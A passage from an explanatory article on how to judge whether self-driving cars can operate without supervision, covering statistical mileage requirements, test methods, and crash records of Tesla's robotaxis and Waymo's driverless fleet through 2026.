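This method undercounts errors because the software never has to deal with the results of its own decisions. If it would have drifted into a turn-only lane, the human keeps the car in the correct lane, so we never see what the software would have done at the junction from the wrong one. To follow an error through to a crash, engineers again need a simulation, and the longer the simulated car travels on its own, the less the recorded images match what its cameras would have seen.

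### Closed-course tests

On a test track, engineers can send a dummy pedestrian into the road or park a truck across a lane as often as they like, with nobody there to correct the car. These tests give a failure rate per attempt. To turn that into a rate per mile, we need to know how often the situation arises on real roads.

The number of tests matters too. A car that runs one red light in 100 has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row. In a city where it met one red light per mile, it would run one every 100 miles on average, so a perfect score in 300 tests is weak evidence that a car needs no supervision.

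Track tests tend to overcount errors if engineers choose unusually hard situations, and to undercount them because engineers can only stage situations they have thought of. They are more useful for checking other methods. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo uses closed courses to confirm, for instance, that its cars brake as hard in reality as in the simulator. Waymo considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient by itself.

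### How many miles are enough

The most direct way to measure the unsupervised crash rate is to let the car drive unsupervised and count the crashes. But serious crashes are rare, so the car has to drive a long way.

Suppose crashes happen at random, at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *r* at 95% confidence is the rate at which this chance is 5%, or about 3/*n*. A car that has driven 3 million miles without a crash could still have a true rate as high as one per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than a benchmark, a car must drive about three times the benchmark's average distance between crashes without having one.

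This rule helps in judging claims of perfect records. *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved* (Richman, 2026) reports that David Moss drove 20,000 miles on FSD without an intervention. The rule puts the upper bound on the intervention rate at one every 6,700 miles. His case is also subject to selection bias. If FSD needed an intervention every 5,000 miles on average, about one driver in 55 would still get through 20,000 miles without one, and we would hear about that driver.

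Hand-driven Teslas have a major collision about once every 2 million miles, so a driverless Tesla would need to drive about 6 million miles without one to show that it was at least as safe. If it had one collision, it would need nearly 10 million miles. The benchmark should come from the kind of roads the car uses. On busy streets within towns, hand-driven Teslas have a major collision about once every 1.3 million miles, so a driverless taxi that stayed on such streets would need about 4 million miles without one.

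In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said its taxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). If "notable" included every major collision, the true rate of major collisions could still be as high as one per 127,000 miles. Even if the taxis had none in the nearly two million miles they had covered by the end of September, the rate could be as high as about one per 670,000 miles.

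#### Deaths

Estimating the risk of death requires much longer distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, Kalra and Paddock calculated these distances from the 2013 rates for human driving in the United States, which were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
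|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if there are no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All rows use 95% confidence, and the last also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, and Paddock said even 10 million would be too few for statistical conclusions, according to Fortune (2016).

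In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Koopman and Wagner (2016) did a similar calculation for New York's taxis, which drove about 941 million miles a year. In 2015, the taxis had seven crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or one per 134 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 400 million miles without such a crash to show that it was no worse.

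The FSD fleet no longer has RAND's problem of too few miles. At its April 2026 pace, it covers 275 million miles in under ten days and 11 billion in a little over a year. But a driver supervises those miles, so driving more of them gives a more precise estimate of *em* + *b*, not of *e* + *b*.

#### Software updates

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the crash rate stays the same, but a software update can change it. If we know nothing about what changed, the count of crash-free miles has to start again. In practice, restarting after every update is too strict, since a new parking feature shouldn't make highway driving worse. But retraining a neural network can have side effects, so the maker needs to retest existing behaviors before counting miles driven before the update.

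Tesla's total combines miles driven on many versions of the software. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) lists 6 million miles for 2021, 80 million for 2022, 670 million for 2023, 2.25 billion for 2024 and 4.25 billion for 2025. So about 3 billion of the first 10 billion miles were driven before 2025, and more than 7 billion before 2026.

A large supervised fleet quickly provides the miles needed to measure a new version. If a version stays in use for six weeks, drivers cover over a billion miles with it. Tesla's driverless taxis accumulate miles much more slowly, covering roughly 23,000 a day between late July and the end of September 2026. At that rate, they would need about nine months to reach 6 million. Tesla would probably release several updates in that time, although a growing fleet would reach 6 million sooner.

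Updates also complicate simulation. Schwall and colleagues replayed each takeover with the software the car was running at the time. Newer software would probably have had fewer simulated crashes, but Waymo's engineers had used those same takeovers to improve it, so a good result would have been misleading. A good result would also be misleading if Tesla trained FSD on a set of interventions and then tested it on them.

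Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't establish safety before release by test-driving alone. They recommended simulation, pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. A company can follow this advice by starting with a few driverless cars and adding more as their driving record grows. A small fleet poses little total risk even if its crash rate is uncertain.

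### The 10-billion-mile threshold

Companies sometimes present a total of supervised miles as a milestone toward unsupervised driving. The best-known example is Elon Musk's figure of 10 billion miles. His reason for it, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk*, was that reality has a "super long tail of complexity".

The strongest argument for this view is that more miles give a neural network more examples of rare situations. A situation that arises once every 100 million miles would appear about 100 times in 10 billion miles, which may be enough to learn from. A smaller fleet might encounter it once or never. Waymo, for example, had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by early 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Customers Drive Over 8B Miles With FSD*. Supervised driving is also a relatively safe way to collect these examples, and drivers mark many of them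 by taking over. If Tesla saves the right ones and trains on them well, more miles should reduce *e*.

However, collecting examples of a problem doesn't show that the software has learned to solve it. That requires a separate test, because the mileage total would be the same either way. It is also unclear whether a system needs 10 billion miles. Waymo began driverless service with far fewer, and *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an analysis by Teoh and colleagues in which Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. A system that relies on cameras alone may need more training data than one with lidar and detailed maps, but nobody has shown that it needs that many miles.

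When the fleet passed the 10-billion-mile threshold in May 2026, 聯合新聞網's *特斯拉達成自駕重大里程碑 FSD全球累計里程達100億英里* (2026) reported that the Morgan Stanley analyst Andrew Percoco regarded it as a symbolic milestone that strengthened Tesla's lead. He still wanted more evidence that unsupervised FSD was close.

Tesla hasn't treated the threshold as sufficient. In the spring, Musk guessed that unsupervised FSD for customers might be ready in the fourth quarter of 2026. In October, the company moved the target to the second quarter of 2027 and limited it to owners' cars that join its taxi fleet and stay in its service areas (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of automated driving, said the main obstacles to expanding the taxi service were still technological (ABC Color, 2026, *Tesla prevé ampliar su flota de robotaxis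 a millones de vehículos*). By then, Tesla's fleet had driven several billion miles more than the threshold.

Tesla could make better use of its mileage by publishing the number of crashes that drivers prevented, for each software version and type of road. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) similarly recommends judging FSD under supervision by interventions and signs of near misses as well as collisions.

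### Recognizing limits and stopping safely

Even software that rarely makes driving errors needs other abilities before it can do without a supervisor.

First, the system must recognize when it has reached its limits. FSD failed to do this in time in the poor-visibility crashes that NHTSA reviewed. Without a driver who might notice fog that the system misses, the car has to detect it early enough to slow down.

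A company can reduce this problem by keeping its cars out of difficult conditions. In 2019 and 2020, Waymo's driverless cars in Phoenix used only roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph and did not operate in heavy rain or dust storms. In October 2026, Tesla still planned to extend its taxi service to faster roads and more kinds of weather. But a storm can arrive during a trip, so a company can't rely on the forecast alone.

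Second, the car must detect its own faults and keep enough control to deal with them. If a steering motor or the main computer fails in a Level 2 car, the driver can take the wheel. A driverless car needs backup steering, braking, power and computing. Koopman and Wagner suggest "safing missions", in which the backup equipment only has to get the car to a safe place rather than its destination, so it can be simpler and cheaper. They also suggest using separate software, written to stricter safety standards, to monitor the main system, and deliberately introducing faults during tests. Introducing faults lets engineers see how a car responds to a failed camera without driving millions of miles until one fails.

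Third, the car must choose a good place to stop. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which a crash is less likely. A live highway lane, a rail crossing or the entrance to a fire station would be a bad place. The car may have to drive some distance with a damaged sensor to reach a shoulder, and its software has to estimate whether that is more dangerous than stopping immediately.

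The system must also avoid stopping too often. If each car in a fleet of 10,000 taxis drives 200 miles a day and stops unnecessarily once every 1,000 miles, the fleet will make 2,000 unnecessary stops a day, some of them in traffic. If engineers make the system less sensitive, the cars will make fewer of these stops, but they will also fail to stop more often when they should.

After the stop, someone has to help the passengers and move the car. A remote operator may be able to do this if the car has a data connection and the operator isn't busy with other cars.

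Supervised driving gives little evidence about any of these abilities because the driver normally takes over before a Level 2 car in difficulty has to stop by itself. The main exceptions occur when the driver is unresponsive and the car makes the stop. A manufacturer can test the rest on a track, by blocking cameras and disconnecting parts, and then on public roads with a safety monitor who intervenes only if the stop itself becomes dangerous.

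## What happened where the driver was removed

Two taxi services provide some evidence of how cars perform with no driver to take over. Tesla's taxis are the closest test of FSD, since they run a modified version of it. Waymo's use different software and sensors, but they have driven much farther, so we know their crash rates far more precisely.

### Who supervised Tesla's taxis

Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with 10 to 12 Model Ys, according to UA.News' *Tesla robotaxis surpass 10 million autonomous miles*. A safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each car. Tesla started removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. It launched rides without them in Dallas and Houston in April, and in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in July, according to The Standard. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, gave its first public rides in Austin on September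 3, according to MundoNow's *Tesla promete millones de robotaxis mientras su ganancia cae* (2026). The Cybercab has since reached Dallas.

Tesla didn't remove all the monitors at once. A Cybercab in Austin still had one in August, and in mid-October Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported that the service still sometimes used them. California requires a human driver in Tesla's San Francisco Bay Area service, so Tesla leaves that service out of its driverless mileage.

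| Date in 2026 | Total miles with no employee in the car |
|---|---|
| July 22 | 380,000 |
| September 3 | 1 million |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million |
| October 18 | 3.1 million |
| October 25 | 3.6 million |

These totals are Tesla's own. The September 3 figure comes from Dow (2026), *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*, and the October figures come from Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé*. Of the first 3.1 million miles, about two-thirds were in Austin, about 28% were at night, and under 4% were in rain.

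On December 2, Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this includes supervised driving. To reach 10 million unsupervised miles, the fleet would have had to average about 167,000 miles a day after October 25, more than twice its pace in the week before. A growing fleet could have done that, but using the 10 million figure to calculate a crash rate would be unwise.

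The size of the fleet is also uncertain. Tesla Mag found 970 Tesla taxis on the Texas state register on October 25, including 463 Cybercabs. The fleet averaged less than 80 miles per registered car per day, so many of the cars were probably idle or lightly used.

Tesla does not appear to have let any owner's car drive unsupervised yet, so the existing evidence comes from cars that Tesla maintains, in areas it has chosen, with its staff available to help.

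### The first nine crashes

According to Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Tesla reported nine taxi crashes over roughly 500,000 miles from July to November 2025. All the cars had human monitors. The crashes included two with SUVs (one caused a minor injury), two with stationary objects, one with a cyclist, and one with an animal at 27 mph.

Nine crashes in 500,000 miles is one every 55,000 miles. If crashes happen at random, the 95% interval for the long-run rate is one per 29,000 miles to one per 122,000. The mileage is also uncertain. Fortune (2026) gives about 700,000 paid miles through November, which would make the rate one per 78,000. Fortune also counts 14 crashes by mid-January over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000.

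Electrek compared the nine crashes with a human average of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles and concluded that the taxis crashed nine times as often. This comparison is unfair to Tesla in several ways:

- **The human figure counts crashes, not vehicles.** If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. Waymo uses this example on its safety data page and gives national totals for 2022 of 5.9 million police-reported crashes, 10.5 million crashed vehicles and 3.2 trillion miles. That is one crash every 540,000 miles, but one crashed vehicle every 304,000. The second figure is the right one to compare with a taxi fleet.
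- **Police don't hear of many human crashes.** According to an NHTSA estimate that Waymo cites, they miss 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes. Allowing for this, a human driver crashes about once every 120,000 to 210,000 miles, depending on the mix of the two. A taxi company has to report some scrapes too minor even for those figures.
- **The national average includes highways.** The taxis were driving on city streets, where crashes are more frequent.

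The comparison is also biased in Tesla's favor. Monitors were there to stop some errors from becoming crashes, and we don't know how many they stopped. The cars were new and kept to a small area, whereas the human average includes drunk drivers and worn-out cars. We therefore can't tell from the nine crashes whether the software alone was better or worse than a human driver.

### Crashes under remote operators

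Until spring 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold its descriptions of the taxi crashes. The unredacted versions became public in May. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes two crashes in Austin in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a monitor asked for help, and the operator took over, sped up, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, an operator drove into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Neither car had a passenger. In other crashes, taxis clipped the mirrors of two vehicles and hit a dog that had run into the street; the dog survived.

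By November, Motorhead had found five crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving, three of them since Tesla began removing monitors. In four of the five, the taxi had stopped or couldn't continue before the operator took control. Tesla reported the automated system as "verified engaged" in all five. In two, it did not list the remote operator in the field for who was driving, so readers could learn of the operator's role only from the narrative. Anyone who sorted the reports by those fields alone would wrongly attribute the operator's steering to the software.

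The software still played a part, since the car would not have needed an operator if it had continued safely by itself. But stopping because it is stuck would not lead to a crash if nobody acted, so it doesn't count toward *e*, the rate of errors that would, in the model of supervised driving. The risk comes from how the company gets the car moving again. Motorhead found no crashes under a remote driver in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another driverless-taxi company. Waymo's remote staff advise the car but don't drive it.

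The three most recent cases, in which remote operators were driving, may make up an eighth of Tesla's driverless crashes. Remote operators presumably drove far less than an eighth of the miles, so their crash rate per mile was probably much higher than the software's. Tesla would need to publish how many miles the remote operators drove to settle this.

### Crashes without a monitor

Motorhead counts 43 Tesla taxi crashes in NHTSA's file through September 2026, 19 with a monitor and 24 without. The crashes without a monitor began in May, with three a month through July, nine in August and six in September.

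Tesla's mileage announcements suggest that crashes grew more slowly than mileage in August and September, although Motorhead describes a surge and claims the opposite. The taxis had driven roughly 510,000 miles without monitors by the end of July, with one crash every 57,000 miles. They drove about another 1.5 million miles in August and September, with one crash every 100,000 miles. The difference could be due to chance, and late reports may raise the recent counts, but there is no sign that the rate got worse.

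Overall, there were 24 crashes in 2 million miles, or one per 83,000 miles (95% interval 56,000 to 130,000). With monitors aboard, the rate up to mid-January was one per 57,000 miles (95% interval 34,000 to 105,000). NHTSA's reporting rules were the same throughout. Crashes did not become far more frequent after the monitors left, although they should have if the monitors had been preventing 99 in 100 of the crashes the software would otherwise have caused and nothing else had changed.

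There are several possible reasons. Tesla probably improved the software, and it could choose to remove monitors first where the cars did well. A monitor in the passenger seat can also do less than a driver with a wheel and pedals. Many of the crashes were also ones that nobody in the taxi could have prevented. According to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*, the taxi's median speed before the 43 crashes was 1 mph and the highest was 29 mph, so in many of them the taxi was standing still or barely moving.

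#### Tesla's zeros

Tesla reports that its taxis injured no one, had no airbag deployments, and hit no pedestrians or cyclists in the 3.1 million miles they drove up to October 18. It estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 collisions with injuries and 4.1 with airbag deployments over the same distance.

Tesla's injury figure counts an injury only if the taxi made the first contact. This excludes a crash in which another vehicle pushed an SUV into a taxi waiting at a stop sign, and someone went to hospital. That crash is probably the one driverless injury crash in Motorhead's count. Excluding it makes sense for assigning blame, but not for comparing the taxis with human drivers if Tesla's estimate for those drivers includes crashes that others started.

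The airbag figure is more useful. If the taxis deployed airbags as often as manually driven Teslas have major collisions on busy town streets, we would expect 2.4 deployments in 3.1 million miles, with a 9% chance of none. At Tesla's benchmark rate for the average driver, we would expect 4.1, and the chance of none would be under 2%. The taxis probably do better than the average human driver on this measure, but we can't yet conclude that they do better than a person driving a Tesla.

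The result also helps estimate how many critical disengagements prevent a major collision, which the supervised record left open. If one in 100 did, the taxis would have had about 16 major collisions at the rate of critical disengagements that volunteers reported for version 14 of FSD. If one in 1,000 did, they would have had about two, which is compatible with having had none. So very few critical disengagements prevent a serious crash, or the taxis drive in easier conditions than owners' cars, and probably both. For example, none of the 43 crashes happened on a highway, and a company can keep its taxis away from junctions they handle badly.

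### The Cybercab's first eight crashes

In November, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) described eight crashes in the two months since the driverless service launched. Four involved the taxi service, and one of those happened before public rides began. The details below come from AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article written with AI and then edited. It gives NHTSA's report numbers for the four test crashes, and its account matches UA.News' summary of Electrek's findings.

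| Month | Place | Supervisor | Cybercab's speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Austin, parking lot | Safety monitor | 5 mph | Drove into a large pothole full of water |
| September | Austin, parking lot exit | None | Stopped | Another vehicle backed into it |
| September | Austin, in traffic | None | Stopped | A pickup hit it from behind |
| September | Austin, parking lot | None | Up to 3 mph | Drove over a concrete edge and a sidewalk, then dropped off a curb with a passenger aboard |
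| September | Philadelphia, highway | Test driver | 53 mph | Collision with a car, injuries unknown |
| September | Austin, highway | Test driver | 5 mph | Collision with an SUV, one person in hospital |
| September | Lehi, Utah, intersection | Test driver | 11 mph | Collision with an SUV, minor injury |
| September | Tampa, highway | Test driver | Stopped | Collision with a car, damage only |

The Cybercab clearly made an error in two of the eight crashes, the ones involving the pothole and the curb. In two others, another driver hit it. We don't know who caused the four test crashes, because Tesla withheld the narratives.

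Tesla reported the crashes of its Cybercab test prototypes, which have steering wheels and drivers, as Level 2. But under NHTSA's order, the category depends on what the finished product is meant to do, and the Cybercab is plainly meant to drive itself. Tesla could argue that Level 2 is correct because the test cars were running its supervised software.

The category affects the count, because companies have to report fewer kinds of Level 2 crash. The Lehi and Tampa crashes put nobody in hospital and involved only other vehicles, so Tesla probably had to report them because an airbag deployed. If the test cars also had minor scrapes like those in Austin, Tesla wouldn't have had to report them. Comparing four test crashes with four taxi crashes therefore can't show which kind of driving was safer.

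A ninth crash happened in October, when a Cybercab lost its driver-side door panel in Philadelphia. The cause is unknown, and Tesla has no permit to run driverless taxis there, according to *Tesla Cybercab loses its entire door panel in a Philadelphia crash* (Lambert, 2026).

NHTSA is also auditing whether the Cybercab meets federal vehicle standards. It opened the audit the day after public rides began (6abc's *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis* (2026)). The audit is about the vehicle's missing controls and how Tesla certified it, so it isn't evidence of driving errors.

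### Speeding in school zones

On October 12, 2026, NHTSA posted the petition about Tesla's taxis speeding in active school zones. The agency estimates that the petition covers about 1,000 Cybercabs and Model Ys. NHTSA hadn't decided whether to open a full investigation when Claims Journal reported on the petition.

The four alleged incidents are too few to calculate how often the taxis speed. The petitioner's videos could still be good evidence of the error if they show the sign, the time and the car's speed. If the taxis misread a sign or have the wrong school hours in their maps, they will probably repeat the mistake every school day. A supervisor might correct it, though many human drivers also speed past schools.

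The crash file contains none of this, because speeding past a school usually harms nobody. Someone had to film the cars.

### Waymo's record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It added about 100 million in the first half of the year, or nearly 4 million a week. In late October, Tesla's taxis passed Waymo's in Austin for one week, but Waymo still drove seven times as far nationally (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

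Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers covers 56.7 million miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) took human crashes from police records and human mileage from state data. It included only passenger vehicles in the places where Waymo operates, on the types of road Waymo used, which excluded freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most, and raised the human rate of injury crashes to account for those not reported to police. For Waymo, it used the crashes the company had reported to NHTSA, regardless of fault.

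By this method, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo has since applied the same method to all 271.3 million miles, but the new results haven't been peer-reviewed.

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
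| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Airbag in the Waymo itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% lower |

The results have been fairly stable as the fleet has grown. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports an 80% reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles.

The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers varies greatly by type of crash. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected at human rates. Most of those 88 were probably other drivers hitting a Waymo, which software can do little to prevent. The 88 make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, so a company that counted only crashes in which its own car made the first contact, as Tesla does for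 injuries, could report a much lower number from the same driving.

#### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's own researchers did this work and chose the benchmarks, but Waymo publishes the mileage and the list of crashes, so outsiders can redo the calculation. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's own study, published in July 2026, found 81% fewer injury crashes and 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile. Streetsblog USA (2026) reports that the overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, perhaps because of inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

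The benchmark also includes old cars and drunk drivers. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study, which Waymo worked on with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. The study doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers, for whom nobody has good mileage data.

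Waymo also can't adjust the comparison for the time of day, it pools many versions of its software, and it hasn't driven far enough to measure deaths separately. The comparison leaves out freeways, so it provides little evidence about the high-speed crashes that killed people using Autopilot and BlueCruise.

#### What Waymo had predicted

Waymo is a rare case in which an estimate made while drivers were still in the cars can be checked against driverless results. The real and simulated contacts from its 2019 driving around Phoenix included eight severe enough to set off an airbag, or 1.3 per million miles. Over 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix, the actual rate has been 0.30 per million.

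The simulation therefore overestimated the later risk about fourfold. With only eight events, chance could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. Waymo made cautious assumptions about other drivers, and it has had years to improve the software since. Its estimate was useful because it erred on the safe side and Waymo had examined what each takeover prevented. Tesla hasn't published a similar estimate for FSD, so we can't check how well one would have predicted the taxis' record.

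#### School buses

Waymo has a low crash rate, but its cars' errors around school buses led to a recall. In late 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into incidents in which Waymo cars failed to slow or stop fully for school buses, and the NTSB began its own several months later. A car that passes a stopped bus usually hits nobody, so Waymo's cars could keep making this error and still have an excellent crash record over hundreds of millions of miles. The regulators were right not to wait for an injury, because children getting off a bus depend on every car stopping.

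### A driver on call

Mercedes's Level 3 feature, Drive Pilot, falls between supervised FSD and a driverless taxi because the driver may look away until the car signals them to take over.

The driver can still help with problems that the system recognizes in time, such as a storm or a failing sensor. The driver can't be expected to catch silent failures, so the model's *m*, the share of those errors that the supervisor misses, is close to one. Level 3 therefore needs software that is nearly as good at avoiding silent failures as a driverless taxi's, though it can rely on a human for some of the difficult stops. Mercedes doesn't appear to have published a crash rate for Drive Pilot that would show how well this works.

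### Which errors appeared

The events in these services fall into three groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Errors a supervisor could have caught | Tesla taxis driving off a curb, clipping mirrors and allegedly speeding in school zones; Waymo cars passing school buses |
| Problems that arise only without a driver | Crashes under remote operators, stranded cars, drop-offs far from the destination |
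| Crashes that can happen either way | A pickup hitting a stopped Cybercab, a car backing into one, a dog running into the street |

A supervised record should help us predict the first group. An owner who saw the car heading for a curb at 3 mph would have had plenty of time to brake. But supervisors don't catch everything, even at low speed. The Cybercab that drove into the pothole had a monitor aboard. Parking lots may also be worse for a taxi than for a private car, because the taxi has to enter them to pick people up, while an owner can park by hand.

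The second group hardly appears in supervised data. When a supervised car gets stuck, the driver steers around the obstacle and may not think of it as an error. A driverless taxi has to wait for help and may block traffic while it waits. Motorhead's report includes a video of an Austin police officer talking to a Cybercab's remote operator. Waymo's crash data include any collision with one of its cars that has stopped in the road, but not cases where a stopped taxi only delays an ambulance.

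Passenger stops cause less serious trouble. Reuters reporters found that Tesla's taxis sometimes dropped riders a 15-minute walk or drive from where they wanted to go, even inside the service area. One reporter in Dallas needed nearly two hours for a five-mile trip that normally takes 20 minutes. A car that avoids difficult places to stop may have fewer crashes, but its passengers have to cover the remaining distance some other way.

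The third group corresponds to *b* in the model, the crashes that neither the system nor a supervisor could prevent. Removing the driver shouldn't change their number much, unless the car brakes or stops in ways other drivers don't expect. If a driverless car waits in a traffic lane for a remote operator and someone hits it from behind, the report may look the same as one for an ordinary rear-end collision. To tell them apart, we would need to know why the car had stopped and how long it had been there.
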